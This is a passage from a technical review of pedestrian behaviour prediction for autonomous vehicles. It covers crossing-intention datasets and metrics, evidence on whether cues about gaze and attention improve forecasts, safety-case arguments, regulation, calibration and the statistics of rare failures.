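The absence of a driver may make little difference to how pedestrians cross in front of an AV. AlAdawy and colleagues cite a 2016 field study of a car that appeared to be driverless, in which most pedestrians crossed by watching how it moved, although 80% of those interviewed had noticed that the driver was missing. In another study they cite, many people said they would not cross in front of a driverless vehicle because nobody could confirm having seen them. As with eye contact, the cues people say they need may differ from those they use on the street.

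Lights, signs and gentle braking all depend on the pedestrian watching the car, so they work worst for people who are looking at a phone or cannot see. A horn can alert these pedestrians, but it may startle them into stopping in the road, and people would soon object to a car that sounded its horn at every pedestrian whose behaviour it couldn't predict. The car still has to be going slowly enough to stop for someone who hasn't noticed it and may not notice its signals.

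## Whether mental-state models predict better

An unreliable cue can still improve a forecast if it adds information that the rest of the scene lacks. Testing whether cues about attention and intention do this requires comparing methods on the same people, inputs and predicted outcome, and few studies meet all three conditions.

### Straight lines and hand-built models

The simplest baseline is the constant-velocity model, which assumes a pedestrian will keep walking in a straight line at the same speed and needs no training. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) found that it could outperform the best neural networks of the time. They attributed this partly to the networks learning the surroundings in their training data, which made them less accurate in new places. They also concluded that a pedestrian's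 past movement is irrelevant to the forecast and that interactions between people are too complex to predict.

Networks have improved a lot, but straight-line prediction is still a useful check on any claim that a model understands people, provided that researchers score predictions for people who stop separately from predictions for those who keep going, as Roth and colleagues did.

Pool, Kooij and Gavrila (2021), in *Crafted vs. Learned Representations in Predictive Models*, compared a hand-built model with a learned one in a scenario where a cyclist approaching a junction may turn left in front of the car. The hand-built model was a Bayesian network with named variables, of the kind Kooij and colleagues had used for pedestrians. The learned model was a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of its past inputs in a form that nobody specified.

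The hand-built model and the network used the same three cues: the distance to the junction, the time until the car would overtake, and whether the cyclist had put out an arm. Both also had their parameters tuned in the same way to improve the forecast. Their average errors one second ahead were roughly equal, at 23–39 cm for the hand-built model and 31–34 cm for the network. But the network assigned significantly more probability to where the cyclists actually went, which matters to a planner.

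The hand-built model's one remaining advantage is that an engineer can read its variables. However, the cyclist signalled an intention with an outstretched arm, so neither model had to infer it from subtle behaviour, and neither represented what the cyclist believed about the car.

### What the crossing datasets contain

Much of the research on pedestrians tries to predict whether a person will cross in front of the car. Four dashcam datasets matter most for this task. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) describes JAAD and PIE, the two that researchers use most. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) compares them with PSI and introduces an Indian dataset.

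| Dataset | Video | Pedestrians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JAAD | 346 clips of 5–10 s from North America and Europe | 2,786, of whom 686 have behaviour labels |
| PIE | more than six hours in Toronto, with the car's speed | 1,842 |
| PSI | 110 urban videos, extended to 204 in version 2.0 | 180 in the original set |
| IDD-PeD | selections from over 100 hours in a dense South Asian city, by day and night | about 5,000 |

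Some labels record whether the pedestrian started to cross, and others give an observer's opinion of what she intended. The PIE dataset has both. The PSI dataset has observers' opinions, which can change from moment to moment, and their written reasons.

*Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) scores its model on predicting whether the person crossed, whereas a model scores well on PSI by agreeing with observers.

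Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, reached 88% accuracy on PSI 1.0, against 83% for the best earlier models. Their model's inputs include "psychological attention" features such as gaze, hesitation and commitment, but it extracts these from text written by the observers who judged the pedestrians' intentions. If an observer explains a judgement by writing that the pedestrian is looking at the car and hesitating, a model that reads the explanation already has much of the answer. A car would have no such text, and the earlier models worked from the video, so the comparison does not show that psychological features improve prediction.

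### What the scores mean

Researchers report accuracy, the share of right answers, but it can make a model look better than it is when one answer is much more common. In the PIE dataset, about 27% of the test clips that end four seconds before the event show someone who goes on to cross. A program that always answers "no" on these clips is right about 73% of the time and misses every crossing.

The F1 score is meant to prevent this. Precision is the share of predicted crossings that happen, recall is the share of actual crossings that the model predicted, and

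F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "no" has an F1 of zero, while one that always answers "yes" has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of people who cross. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.43 on those PIE clips, and would give 0.75 if 60% of people crossed. Ashayer and colleagues' precision and recall imply that about 60% of the cases in PSI 2.0 were crossings, so their F1 of 0.78 is only about 0.03 higher than always answering "yes" would give.

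AUC (area under the curve) is harder to inflate by guessing than F1. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser, so guessing gives 0.5. When Li, Zhong and Müller gave their model only the pedestrian's position in the image, it did no better than guessing and mostly predicted that pedestrians would cross. Its F1 on the labelled part of JAAD was still 0.75, but its AUC was 0.48.

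Clip selection also makes the task easier than driving. In the usual benchmark, the model's input is half a second of video that ends one to two seconds before an event. For a pedestrian who crosses, the event is the start of the crossing. For anyone else, it is the last frame in which they are visible. A car has to make forecasts for everyone many times a second, without any signal that an event is coming, and most of those people are not about to cross.

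Li, Zhong and Müller's full model had an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of 0.82 on PIE, with a precision of 83% and a recall of 81%. From these figures, it wrongly predicted a crossing for about 6.5% of the people who didn't cross. If only 2% of the pedestrians in view on an ordinary street were about to cross, the model, with the same error rates, would be right about only one in five of the crossings it predicted.

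### Cues about the person and cues about the scene

Removing one kind of input at a time gives a rough idea of what each contributes. Three of the studies did this, and the table gives their F1 scores:

| Test | All inputs | Without cues about the person | Without cues about the situation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSI 1.0, agreeing with observers | 0.90 | 0.88 (no attention features) | 0.75 (no situational features) |
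| PIE, 1–2 s ahead | 0.82 | 0.80 (no gaze, gestures, or walking or standing) | 0.71 (no vehicle speed) |
| PIE, 4 s ahead | 0.55 | 0.55 (no head and gaze cue) | 0.38 (no vehicle speed) |

In all three, the situation mattered much more. The PSI row is the weakest evidence, because the situational features include a numerical summary of text, so removing them may have removed the observers' explanations too. Personal cues looked more useful on JAAD, where removing them cut Li, Zhong and Müller's accuracy from 74% to 68%, about as much as removing information about the car or the road.

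Cues about the person do help predict whether they will cross. Vinkestijn and You analysed PIE and found that four seconds before the event, 73% of people who went on to cross had their head turned to the road, compared with 37% of those who didn't. If 27% of people cross, Bayes' rule gives a useful but modest shift: seeing a head turned to the road raises the chance of crossing to 42%, and seeing it turned away lowers it to 14%. In the same study, an AI model that received only the head and gaze cue had an F1 of 0.50 at four seconds, up from 0.31 with no cues. The cue became redundant once the model had the other cues.

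In PIE, looking towards the road makes crossing more likely, whereas in Kooij and colleagues' has-seen-vehicle model, looking at the car made it less likely. The findings are compatible because everybody in Kooij's recordings wanted to cross, so a look was evidence of what they knew. Many people in PIE are just walking along the pavement, so a look is evidence of what they want. This favours representing belief and desire separately, since a model with a single number for "attention" could make wrong predictions when moved from one setting to the other.

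Vehicle speed may help predict crossings in PIE partly because a person was driving when researchers recorded the data. If she slowed down, she may have already judged that the pedestrian would cross, in which case the model partly relies on her forecast. Slowing may also have caused the crossing by making it safe. In an AV, software sets the speed, so the human driver's judgement is no longer available. The model's forecast could also reinforce itself, because the car slows when the model predicts a crossing, and the lower speed then raises the predicted chance of one.

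None of the models in the table has a variable for what the pedestrian believes or wants. They use cues related to mental states, and the ablations measure how much those cues improve prediction. The closest evidence on whether inferring beliefs improves prediction is still Kooij and Roth's small sets of staged encounters.

### Looking further ahead and in other places

Inferring what somebody wants should pay off most at longer horizons, before she has started to move. Of 40 papers on predicting crossings that Vinkestijn and You counted, only 14 tested more than two seconds ahead. Their own system, GLANCE-LT, combines two models. One, called TrEP, uses only the movement of the box around the pedestrian and the car's speed. The other is a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, and they fine-tuned it on PIE. Its instructions tell it to check seven cues, including gaze,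 waiting at the kerb, traffic lights and other people crossing. The table gives F1, with accuracy in brackets:

| Seconds ahead | Position and speed only (TrEP) | Vision-language model | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 (87%) | 0.60 (80%) | 0.78 (87%) |
| 2 | 0.72 (84%) | 0.63 (81%) | 0.74 (85%) |
| 3 | 0.68 (81%) | 0.58 (80%) | 0.73 (84%) |
| 4 | 0.62 (78%) | 0.55 (77%) | 0.66 (81%) |

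The model that uses only position and speed does better at every horizon than the one with access to gaze and the scene. Adding the vision-language model helps most at three seconds, where F1 rises by 0.05. When the researchers removed all seven cues from the vision-language model's instructions, the combined system did no better at four seconds than TrEP alone, so the gain comes from the cues. But these include the traffic light and the car's speed, so the gain can't be credited to inferring mental states.

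The models did much worse in unfamiliar places. Vinkestijn and You tested the PIE-trained models on JAAD without retraining them, and at three seconds TrEP's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.44, which is no better than guessing. The vision-language model's fell from 0.83 to 0.57. At four seconds the vision-language model scored 0.63 and most of the others were at or below chance, which Vinkestijn and You take as a sign that reading the scene generalises better. They may be right, but JAAD has only 59 usable clips at that horizon, so a score of 0.63 is consistent with a true AUC anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.78.

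Bokkasam and colleagues tested eight existing models on IDD-PeD, an Indian dataset, predicting one to two seconds ahead. The best model, PCPA, had an AUC of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.33, compared with 0.86 and 0.77 on PIE. Because IDD-PeD has its own training data, these scores don't measure how well a model trained elsewhere transfers to India. The streets in IDD-PeD seem harder to predict. Many have no signals or crosswalks, drivers rarely give way, and pedestrians keep adjusting their pace and path as they cross. The recording car is often stationary in PIE, while its median speed in IDD-PeD is 30 km/h. PCPA's AUC was also lower at night (0.65) than by day (0.74).

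IDD-PeD includes labels for people who are distracted or looking over their shoulder at the car. The eight models were designed before these labels existed, so the study doesn't show whether using the labels would improve predictions where road rules explain less of people's behaviour.

### Asking a general-purpose model

A vision-language model has learned from a lot of text about people, so it might infer intentions without any training on traffic. In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025) asked four such models whether a marked pedestrian would cross, and searched automatically for the best wording. On their validation clips, accuracy was 54% with a simple question, 62% with an instruction to observe posture and body orientation, and 72% with a description of how the car's speed had changed.

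GPT-4V, the best of the four, then had an accuracy of 81% and an F1 of 0.73 on PIE, compared with 91% and 0.84 for PIP-Net, a specialised model. On JAAD, GPT-4V was slightly more accurate than the specialised models (74% against 70%) but had a lower F1. It was level with PIP-Net on a small set of busy junctions. Azarmi and colleagues conclude that the large models consistently outperform conventional ones, but their own PIE results contradict this. The forecasts reach only 16 video frames ahead, about half a second.

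Prompts scored lower when they used words such as "desire", "feel" and "tendency", and higher when they used "posture", "movement" and "orientation". This is limited evidence, because it shows only that GPT-4V answered better when prompts directed it to visible things, and GPT-4V is now several generations old.

### Whether better forecasts make better driving

All these scores come from open-loop tests, in which the software makes forecasts about a recording and cannot affect what happens in it. In a closed-loop test, the software drives, usually in simulation, and its actions affect what happens next.

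How well a planner matches recorded human driving can be a poor guide to how well it drives in simulation. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) tested planners both ways on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving. The best planner in simulation generated a few candidate paths along the lane, simulated each one on the assumption that every other road user would keep a constant velocity, and picked the best. It drove better than learned planners but matched the human driver's recorded path poorly. The planner that matched that path best was a network whose only inputs were the centre of the lane and the car's own state, and it drove badly.

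Learned planners have improved since then. In ordinary traffic, a sophisticated forecast rarely helps the planner, because a car that updates its plan ten times a second can correct a crude forecast before it matters. Two seconds of warning are useful when someone makes a late, sudden movement, but such cases barely affect an average over thousands of routine scenes.

Tran and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, put different forecasters into the same driving system and found that displacement error on recordings was a poor guide to how well the car drove. They give two reasons. People respond to what the car does, so the behaviour each forecaster has to predict differs from the behaviour in the recording. A slower forecaster also leaves the planner working with older information.

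A low prediction error can also hide behaviour unlike a person's. In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan and colleagues examined three learned models of motorway driving the way psychologists would examine human drivers. All three reproduced how speeds and positions determine who goes first at a merge. They were worse at reproducing how drivers change lane to let someone in, and they left smaller gaps than people do when changing lane. A planner that relied on such a model would misjudge how other drivers make room for it when it joins a motorway.

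Pu, Xie and Liu (2026), in *VLM-VPI*, provide a rare closed-loop test of inferred intentions. When a simulated car comes within 15 m of a pedestrian at a junction, one AI model describes the camera image and another decides whether she will give way. If the answer is no, the car brakes in stages, earlier for children and older people. The researchers ran 200 encounters with each version and counted a conflict whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds. They measured accuracy on a separate set of 112 encounters:

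| Version | Intention judged correctly | Conflicts in 200 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule based on distance and speed | 78% | 124 |
| AI models, image only | 83% | 99 |
| AI models, movement only | 84% | 85 |
| AI models, both | 88% | 57 |
| AI models, both, with six real examples | 92% | 33 |

The main comparison, 124 conflicts against 33, is unfair to the fixed rule, which braked once, at full force, when the pedestrian was less than 9.35 m away. The other versions could brake earlier and more gently. The last four rows share the same braking system, so the fall from 99 to 33 is better evidence that judging intentions more accurately prevented conflicts in this simulator.

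It is much less clear how much inferring intentions would help on a real street. The simulator waits for the software at each step, whereas a real car at 30 km/h travels about 8 m for every second the software takes to respond. The reported time savings are also hard to attribute to inferring intentions. With pedestrians who gave way, the best version was 2.3 s faster per encounter than the fixed rule, a total of about 250 s over 108 encounters. But it avoided only five false alarms, so each would have had to add about 50 s to explain the whole saving. The braking systems probably account for most of the difference.

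Pu and colleagues also tested the final version on 24 real clips from PIE. It predicted 21 correctly, and it predicted that two of the 12 people who crossed would give way.

The table omits a simpler policy of braking for every pedestrian 15 m ahead. At 30 km/h, braking at 0.4 g (about 4 m/s²) stops a car in 9 m, so the car would stop with room to spare whatever the pedestrian intended. This policy would lose time at every junction, but without it in the table, nobody can tell how much of the safety came from inferring intentions and how much from braking early. In a separate test, Pu and colleagues kept the judgements of intention the same but extended the braking distances for children by 40%. Conflicts fell from 10 to 4 in 60 runs, entirely because of the larger margin.

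### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares an explicit model of beliefs and desires with a strong learned forecaster when both use the same inputs, training data and planner. Doering and colleagues came close in a simulation, but their simulated pedestrians were programmed to act on beliefs and desires.

A proper test would compare at least four versions of the same car. The first would keep a safety margin and assume that other people move at constant velocity. The second would use a large learned forecaster with access to gaze, posture, phone use and the map. The third, the version under test, would add a layer to that forecaster that estimates what each person has seen and where they want to go. The fourth would instead add a layer of the same size that isn't designed to estimate mental states, to check that any improvement comes from those estimates and not from a bigger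 network.

It is difficult to establish what people were actually aware of, and observers' labels are not good enough. Virtual reality would work better because researchers control when the car becomes visible and can use eye tracking and a question immediately afterwards to determine who noticed it. Participants could also react to the car without danger. The most informative scenes would be those where movement is a poor guide to what the pedestrian knows, such as when a van blocks the pedestrian's view until the last moment or a second car is hidden behind the first. The researchers should leave some of these scenes out of the training data so that they are unfamiliar to every version of the model.

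The experiment is a manageable size. If one version stops in time for 80% of unaware pedestrians and another for 90%, about 200 encounters with each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Collecting them on real streets would take much longer than in the experiment. In Lee and colleagues' observations, about 11% of pedestrians didn't look towards the approaching vehicle, so finding 200 who hadn't looked would mean recording about 1,800 encounters. Few of those 200 would step out in front of the car.

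The versions should be compared on collisions and near misses at the same average journey time, because any car can reduce its collisions by driving more slowly. If the version with beliefs did better only in familiar scenes, the likely reason would be the extra labels it was trained on. If it outperformed the version with the meaningless layer in new blocked-view scenes, that would be much stronger evidence that inferring beliefs helps.

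## What a safety case can claim about predicted behaviour

An experiment with four versions of a car could show whether inferring beliefs improves driving in general. A developer also has to show, in a safety case, that one particular car is safe enough to drive past real pedestrians.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "at 30 mph, the car stops for a pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead". Evidence is what the developer has measured, such as 200 track tests in which the car stopped for a dummy. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it has to show that a dummy on a dry track can stand in for a person on a wet street at night, and this is often the weakest part of the case. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so a complete safety case is shaped like a tree, with evidence at the ends of the branches.

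UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers safety cases for autonomous products without setting a driving test or a pass mark. Developers have to address a long list of hazards and common oversights, submit to an independent assessment, and keep taking measurements that would show if a claim was no longer true. A developer that claims its software rarely mistakes an unaware pedestrian for an aware one would have to keep checking how often that happens.

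ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard, organises the evidence by scenario. A developer describes a scenario with a few numbers, such as how far ahead a pedestrian steps out and how fast she walks, and uses traffic data to find the reasonably foreseeable range. Within that range, the AV should avoid every crash that a competent and careful human driver could have prevented. The standard covers limited-access highways, so a developer would have to adapt its method for city streets.

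If an AV has to avoid the crashes that a hypothetical human driver would have prevented, the standard depends on how well that driver is assumed to anticipate pedestrians' behaviour. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car doing 25 mph. A driver who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 26 m to stop, so the crash counts as unpreventable. A driver who had seen her looking at her phone might already have slowed to 20 mph and would then need only 19 m. If the standard assumes the second driver, the AV has to avoid this crash.

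Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The overall goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and the company sorts hazards into three layers: the vehicle's hardware and software architecture, its driving behaviour, and its operation in service. Forecasts of pedestrian behaviour belong to the behavioural layer. Waymo has published this method but not the complete case, so outsiders can't check what it claims about any particular forecast.

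### What regulators ask about anticipation

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must publish safety principles and use them to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists ten draft principles, including that cars should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively" and be considerate around pedestrians, children, and older and disabled people. Cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's briefing *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

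The government chose to describe careful driving through behaviour an assessor can observe, and the driving-test agency has helped adapt its examiners' framework for AVs. An examiner marks whether a learner slowed for the child at the kerb, whatever the learner was thinking. A car that slows near every child would therefore get the same mark as one that works out which child hasn't looked. The government also left explainability out of the principles, preferring to deal with it elsewhere, so software gets no credit under them for keeping a readable estimate of each person's beliefs.

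A United Nations forum approved rules for automated driving in June 2026, in the form of a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a global technical regulation for others, including the United States. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that they have six months to object to the first, which counts as adopted unless more than a fifth do so. It requires automated driving to be at least as safe as driving by a competent and careful human.

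The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Much will therefore depend on how approval authorities judge an argument about anticipation. The guidance for these authorities was still a draft in 2026. A follow-on group plans to discuss interactions with other road users and the competent and careful driver in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its agenda.

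The law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that the United States supported the UN text, but that NHTSA would have to make its own rule before any of it became binding there. In June NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary federal programme that the previous administration had proposed. The same month it proposed letting driverless cars omit the brake pedal. The cars would still have to stop within the existing distances, but NHTSA treats whether a car brakes at the right moment as a separate question.

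NHTSA plans to address that question with tests of "behavioral competencies". Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to be certain whether a vehicle passes, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A test in which a dummy steps out from behind a van could be that objective. It is much harder to write an objective test of whether software has correctly judged that somebody noticed the car.

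The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (US Congress, 2026), a bill in Congress, would require a safety case for every automated driving system. The manufacturer would have to explain how the system anticipates and responds to potential crashes, and show that it responds appropriately to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The manufacturer would hand over the case only if the government asked for it. In testimony about an earlier draft, Brooks (2026) objected that companies could deploy vehicles commercially without even minimal federal evaluation. The bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before early January 2027, when its term ends.

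These texts neither require nor forbid a car to infer what people believe. A developer that uses such inferences has to decide how much of its safety argument should depend on them.

### A sample argument

Take the claim "the car responds safely to pedestrians who have not seen it". It is too vague to test, so the developer first adds limits. On streets with a speed limit of up to 30 mph, if an unaware pedestrian steps into the car's path at no more than 2 m/s, the car will hit her in fewer than 2% of cases. The 2% is only for illustration. That claim then rests on four smaller ones:

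| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | What could undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection: the car finds and tracks her while it still has room to stop | Detection rates by distance, light, weather, height and use of a wheelchair; counts of lost tracks | Test data with few children or dark streets |
| Awareness: the software rarely treats an unaware person as aware | Virtual-reality or staged encounters in which researchers know who noticed the car | Labels that record onlookers' guesses |
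| Planning: given a sound estimate, the car chooses a speed from which it can stop | Closed-loop simulation, including runs with uncertain estimates | Simulated pedestrians who give way too easily |
| Fallback braking: if the estimate is wrong, the brakes still usually prevent the impact | Track tests on wet and dry roads; runs in which engineers force the estimate to "aware" | A fallback that depends on the same camera as the awareness estimate |

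The developer also has to show that the four together establish the main claim. Suppose detection fails for 0.1% of unaware pedestrians who step out, the software wrongly treats 5% of the rest as aware, and the fallback fails to stop the car in 20% of those misjudged cases. If planning is perfect, the chance of hitting an unaware pedestrian who steps out is 0.1% + 99.9% × 5% × 20%, or about 1.1%, which meets the target.

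Multiplying the 5% by the 20% assumes that the two failures are independent. Low sun could hide a pedestrian's face from the awareness estimator and also delay the fallback's detection of her. If the fallback fails in 60% of the cases where the estimate is wrong, the chance of hitting her is 3.1%. Each part could pass its own test even if the overall claim were false. In Tempe, a single fault, the changing classification, disrupted both the tracking and the forecast.

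The safety argument doesn't always need an estimate of the pedestrian's awareness. A car travelling at 25 mph can stop within 15 m, so if someone steps out at least that far ahead, detection and braking are enough. The estimate matters at speeds where braking alone wouldn't stop the car in time.

### Two mistakes about awareness

Suppose a car doing 30 mph approaches a pedestrian at the kerb. If the software wrongly infers that she has not seen the car, it slows to 20 mph, passes her and speeds up again, delaying its passengers by about 1.4 s. If the software wrongly infers that she has seen the car, it keeps its speed. If she then steps out 15 m ahead, the car hits her at about 18 mph, with a roughly 15% risk of serious injury.

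Some invented figures show how sure the software should be before the car keeps its speed. Count a collision as 100,000 s of delay, which is a little over a day. Slowing is then worthwhile if the chance of a collision is above 1.4 in 100,000. Suppose one unaware pedestrian in 1,000 steps out at the critical moment, and one aware pedestrian in 100,000. If *q* is the chance that she is unaware, the car should keep its speed only if

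*q* × 0.001 + (1 − *q*) × 0.00001 < 0.000014

which means *q* must be below about 0.4%. The software has to be at least 99.6% sure that she has seen the car. If aware people step out even twice in 100,000 times, the car should slow for everyone and no estimate of awareness can justify keeping its speed.

Unnecessary slowing causes problems beyond the delay, and one respondent to an earlier British call for evidence warned that overcautious AVs might make human drivers more aggressive. But a car can speed up again a second after slowing too much, whereas it can't recover the distance it used by failing to slow when it should have.

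Wrongly deciding that a pedestrian has seen the car is the more dangerous mistake, and it is also harder to notice. Needless slowing lengthens journeys and draws complaints from passengers, but a pedestrian who hasn't seen the car nearly always stays on the kerb anyway. A developer that adjusts its software in response to feedback will therefore hear a lot about excessive caution and almost nothing about the opposite error, which pushes it towards making the software less cautious.

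### Adding caution or justifying speed

With the same figures, suppose a car passes a million pedestrians at kerbs, of whom 100,000 are unaware of it. About 100 of the unaware pedestrians and nine of the aware ones step out 15 m ahead of the car, a distance in which it can stop from 20 mph but not from 30 mph. The software treats 5% of the unaware pedestrians as aware and 20% of the aware ones as unaware.

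| Policy | Pedestrians hit | Total delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 mph past everyone | 109 | none |
| 20 mph past everyone | 0 | 390 hours |
| 20 mph unless the software infers that she has seen the car | 12 | 107 hours |

A developer could say that the inference in the last policy only adds caution and prevents 97 collisions, compared with driving past everyone at 30 mph, or that it justifies going faster and causes 12 collisions, compared with driving at 20 mph. Seven of those 12 pedestrians had seen the car, so even perfect estimates of awareness would not have protected them. If each collision counts as 100,000 s, the policy's total is about 450 hours, which is slightly worse than slowing for everyone.

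The car behaves identically under both descriptions, but the developer has to prove different things in the safety case. If the developer can defend 30 mph on other grounds, a failed inference only returns the car to a speed that was already acceptable. If only 20 mph is defensible without the inference, the whole case depends on that 5% error rate. The developer can tell which situation applies by asking whether they would run the car at the same speeds with the inference switched off.

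A developer can build the cautious version into the software by calculating a maximum speed without estimating awareness, then letting an awareness estimate lower that speed but never raise it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or another model built on the assumptions that IEEE 2846 lists, could supply the maximum. With this design, the car loses most of the time the inference could have saved. The developer should also limit how hard the car may brake when an inference is the only reason to brake, because a vehicle behind could hit it.

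The limit can weaken over time. After a year of good results with the inference switched on, engineers may be tempted to raise the maximum speed. The car would then depend on the inference, even though nobody decided that it should. Testing each release with the inference off would expose this dependence.

The same distinction applies to forecasters trained on recorded traffic. If a car doesn't slow because it forecasts that a pedestrian will wait, that forecast needs as much proof as an estimate that she has seen the car. A maximum speed calculated without forecasts still depends on assumptions about people, as the Santa Monica collision showed.

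### Calibration

A car that relies on 99.6% needs that number to mean something. Software is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time. To check, researchers group its estimates by size and count how often each group turned out to be right. Suppose they do this for 10,000 pedestrians in an experiment that establishes who had noticed the car:

| Average estimate that she has seen the car | Pedestrians | Had seen it | Actual rate |
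| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1,000 | 610 | 61% |
| 90% | 3,000 | 2,640 | 88% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 5,760 | 96% |

The average gap between estimate and reality, weighted by the number of people in each row, is only 2.5 percentage points. But the car keeps its speed mainly for people in the bottom row, where the software estimated that 60 of the 6,000 would be unaware and 240 were. The risk in that group is four times the planner's estimate.

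Engineers can correct this by adjusting the software's output so that an estimate of 99% becomes 96%. The planner would then slow for most of these people, which is right given the software's actual accuracy. The correction works only as long as the people on the street resemble those in the experiment.

A safety case needs probability estimates that are calibrated and that distinguish one pedestrian from another. If 90% of pedestrians notice the car, software that gives everyone a 90% chance of noticing is perfectly calibrated but can't identify who is less likely to notice. Calibration matters most for estimates near 0% or 100%, where errors are rarest and so hardest to count.

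On real streets, the developer doesn't know who had noticed the car, but it can check its forecasts of visible events, such as whether a pedestrian stepped out within two seconds, against what happened. This is a strong reason for the safety case to make claims about movement wherever possible, and to treat inferred awareness only as an intermediate step in the software.

### When a person departs from the model

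A model can be calibrated across a population and still predict a particular pedestrian badly. Confidence-aware prediction tries to detect this while the pedestrian is still walking. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, by Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, treats the rationality parameter *β* as a measure of confidence in the model and demonstrates the method with a small drone flying near a person on foot.

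The software keeps a probability for each value of *β* and updates it with Bayes' rule after every step. Suppose it expects a pedestrian to walk straight on, which it values at one unit more than turning left or right. If *β* is 3, the noisy rationality rule gives a 91% chance that she goes straight and about 4.5% for each turn. If *β* is 0.2, the model hardly describes her, and the chances are 38%, 31% and 31%. The software begins 90% sure that *β* is 3, and then she veers left twice:

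| | Chance that the model fits her | Forecast: straight on | Forecast: left | Forecast: right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 90% | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| After one step left | 57% | 68% | 16% | 16% |
| After two steps left | 16% | 46% | 27% | 27% |

If the planner avoids any place the pedestrian has more than a 10% chance of reaching, it doesn't avoid the space to her left at first, but keeps clear of it after one step. It also keeps clear of the space to her right. The software can't identify why she is veering, so it widens the forecast instead of replacing one guess with another. She might be avoiding a puddle that the sensors can't see, and the method works without anyone having listed puddles in advance.

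Long stretches of ordinary behaviour can make the software overconfident. After a pedestrian took five steps straight ahead, it would put the probability that the model fits her at 99.9%, and she would have to veer four times before that fell below 50%. Engineers can prevent this by capping the probability at, say, 90%, so that one odd step is always enough to widen the forecast.

A ceiling doesn't solve the timing problem. The forecast widens only after the person has done something unexpected, and at a kerb that may be stepping into the road. The method also can't detect an unaware pedestrian if the model predicts that everyone walks steadily across, because she does the same. To detect her, it would have to predict that people stop for the car and treat her failure to slow as the warning. For a safety case, the method is therefore good evidence that the car adapts to unusual people who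 are in view for several seconds, but it adds little to the argument for somebody who appears suddenly.

### Why mileage cannot rule out rare failures

If a fleet has a failure rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is

*e*^(−*rn*)

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a failure, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. After a million miles without a failure, the true rate could still be close to three failures per million miles.

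American drivers kill roughly 7,000 pedestrians a year over some 3.3 trillion miles, or about 2.1 per billion miles. A fleet would have to drive 1.4 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show that its rate is lower, and 14 billion to show that it is ten times lower. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 56% chance of covering Waymo's 271 million miles without killing a pedestrian. If a fleet kills one pedestrian, the distance needed to show a lower rate rises from 1.4 to about 2.3 billion miles. City streets have more pedestrians than most roads, so a fair benchmark for robotaxis is probably higher and the distances shorter, but even a benchmark three times as high would require about 470 million miles without a pedestrian death.

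The UK government reached a similar conclusion about numerical targets. Early British deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and crash counts will be available only after ministers have authorised the vehicle.

Counting encounters is more efficient than counting miles. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.4% of the pedestrians whom the software rates as aware are in fact unaware, a developer would need to test about 750 such pedestrians without a mistake, by the rule of three (3/750 = 0.4%). One mistake would raise the number to nearly 1,200. A virtual-reality study could be that large. The result would hold on the street only if people were unaware about as often there as in the study, and if the software read real faces as accurately as simulated ones.

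A fleet could pass 750 pedestrians in a day, but its developer wouldn't know which of them had noticed the car. Mileage is more useful for finding other problems. For example, the developer can count how often its cars brake hard for a pedestrian the software had rated as aware. A rise in that number would be a sign that the safety claim was failing, before anyone was hurt.

### Faces, gaze and consent

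Judging awareness usually means analysing the heads or faces of people who never agreed to it. Under European and British data protection law, images of identifiable people are personal data, and stricter rules cover health data and biometric data used to identify someone. An estimate of head direction doesn't identify anybody, so the stricter rules probably don't apply to it, but a stored note that a pedestrian uses a wheelchair or a white cane may count as health data.

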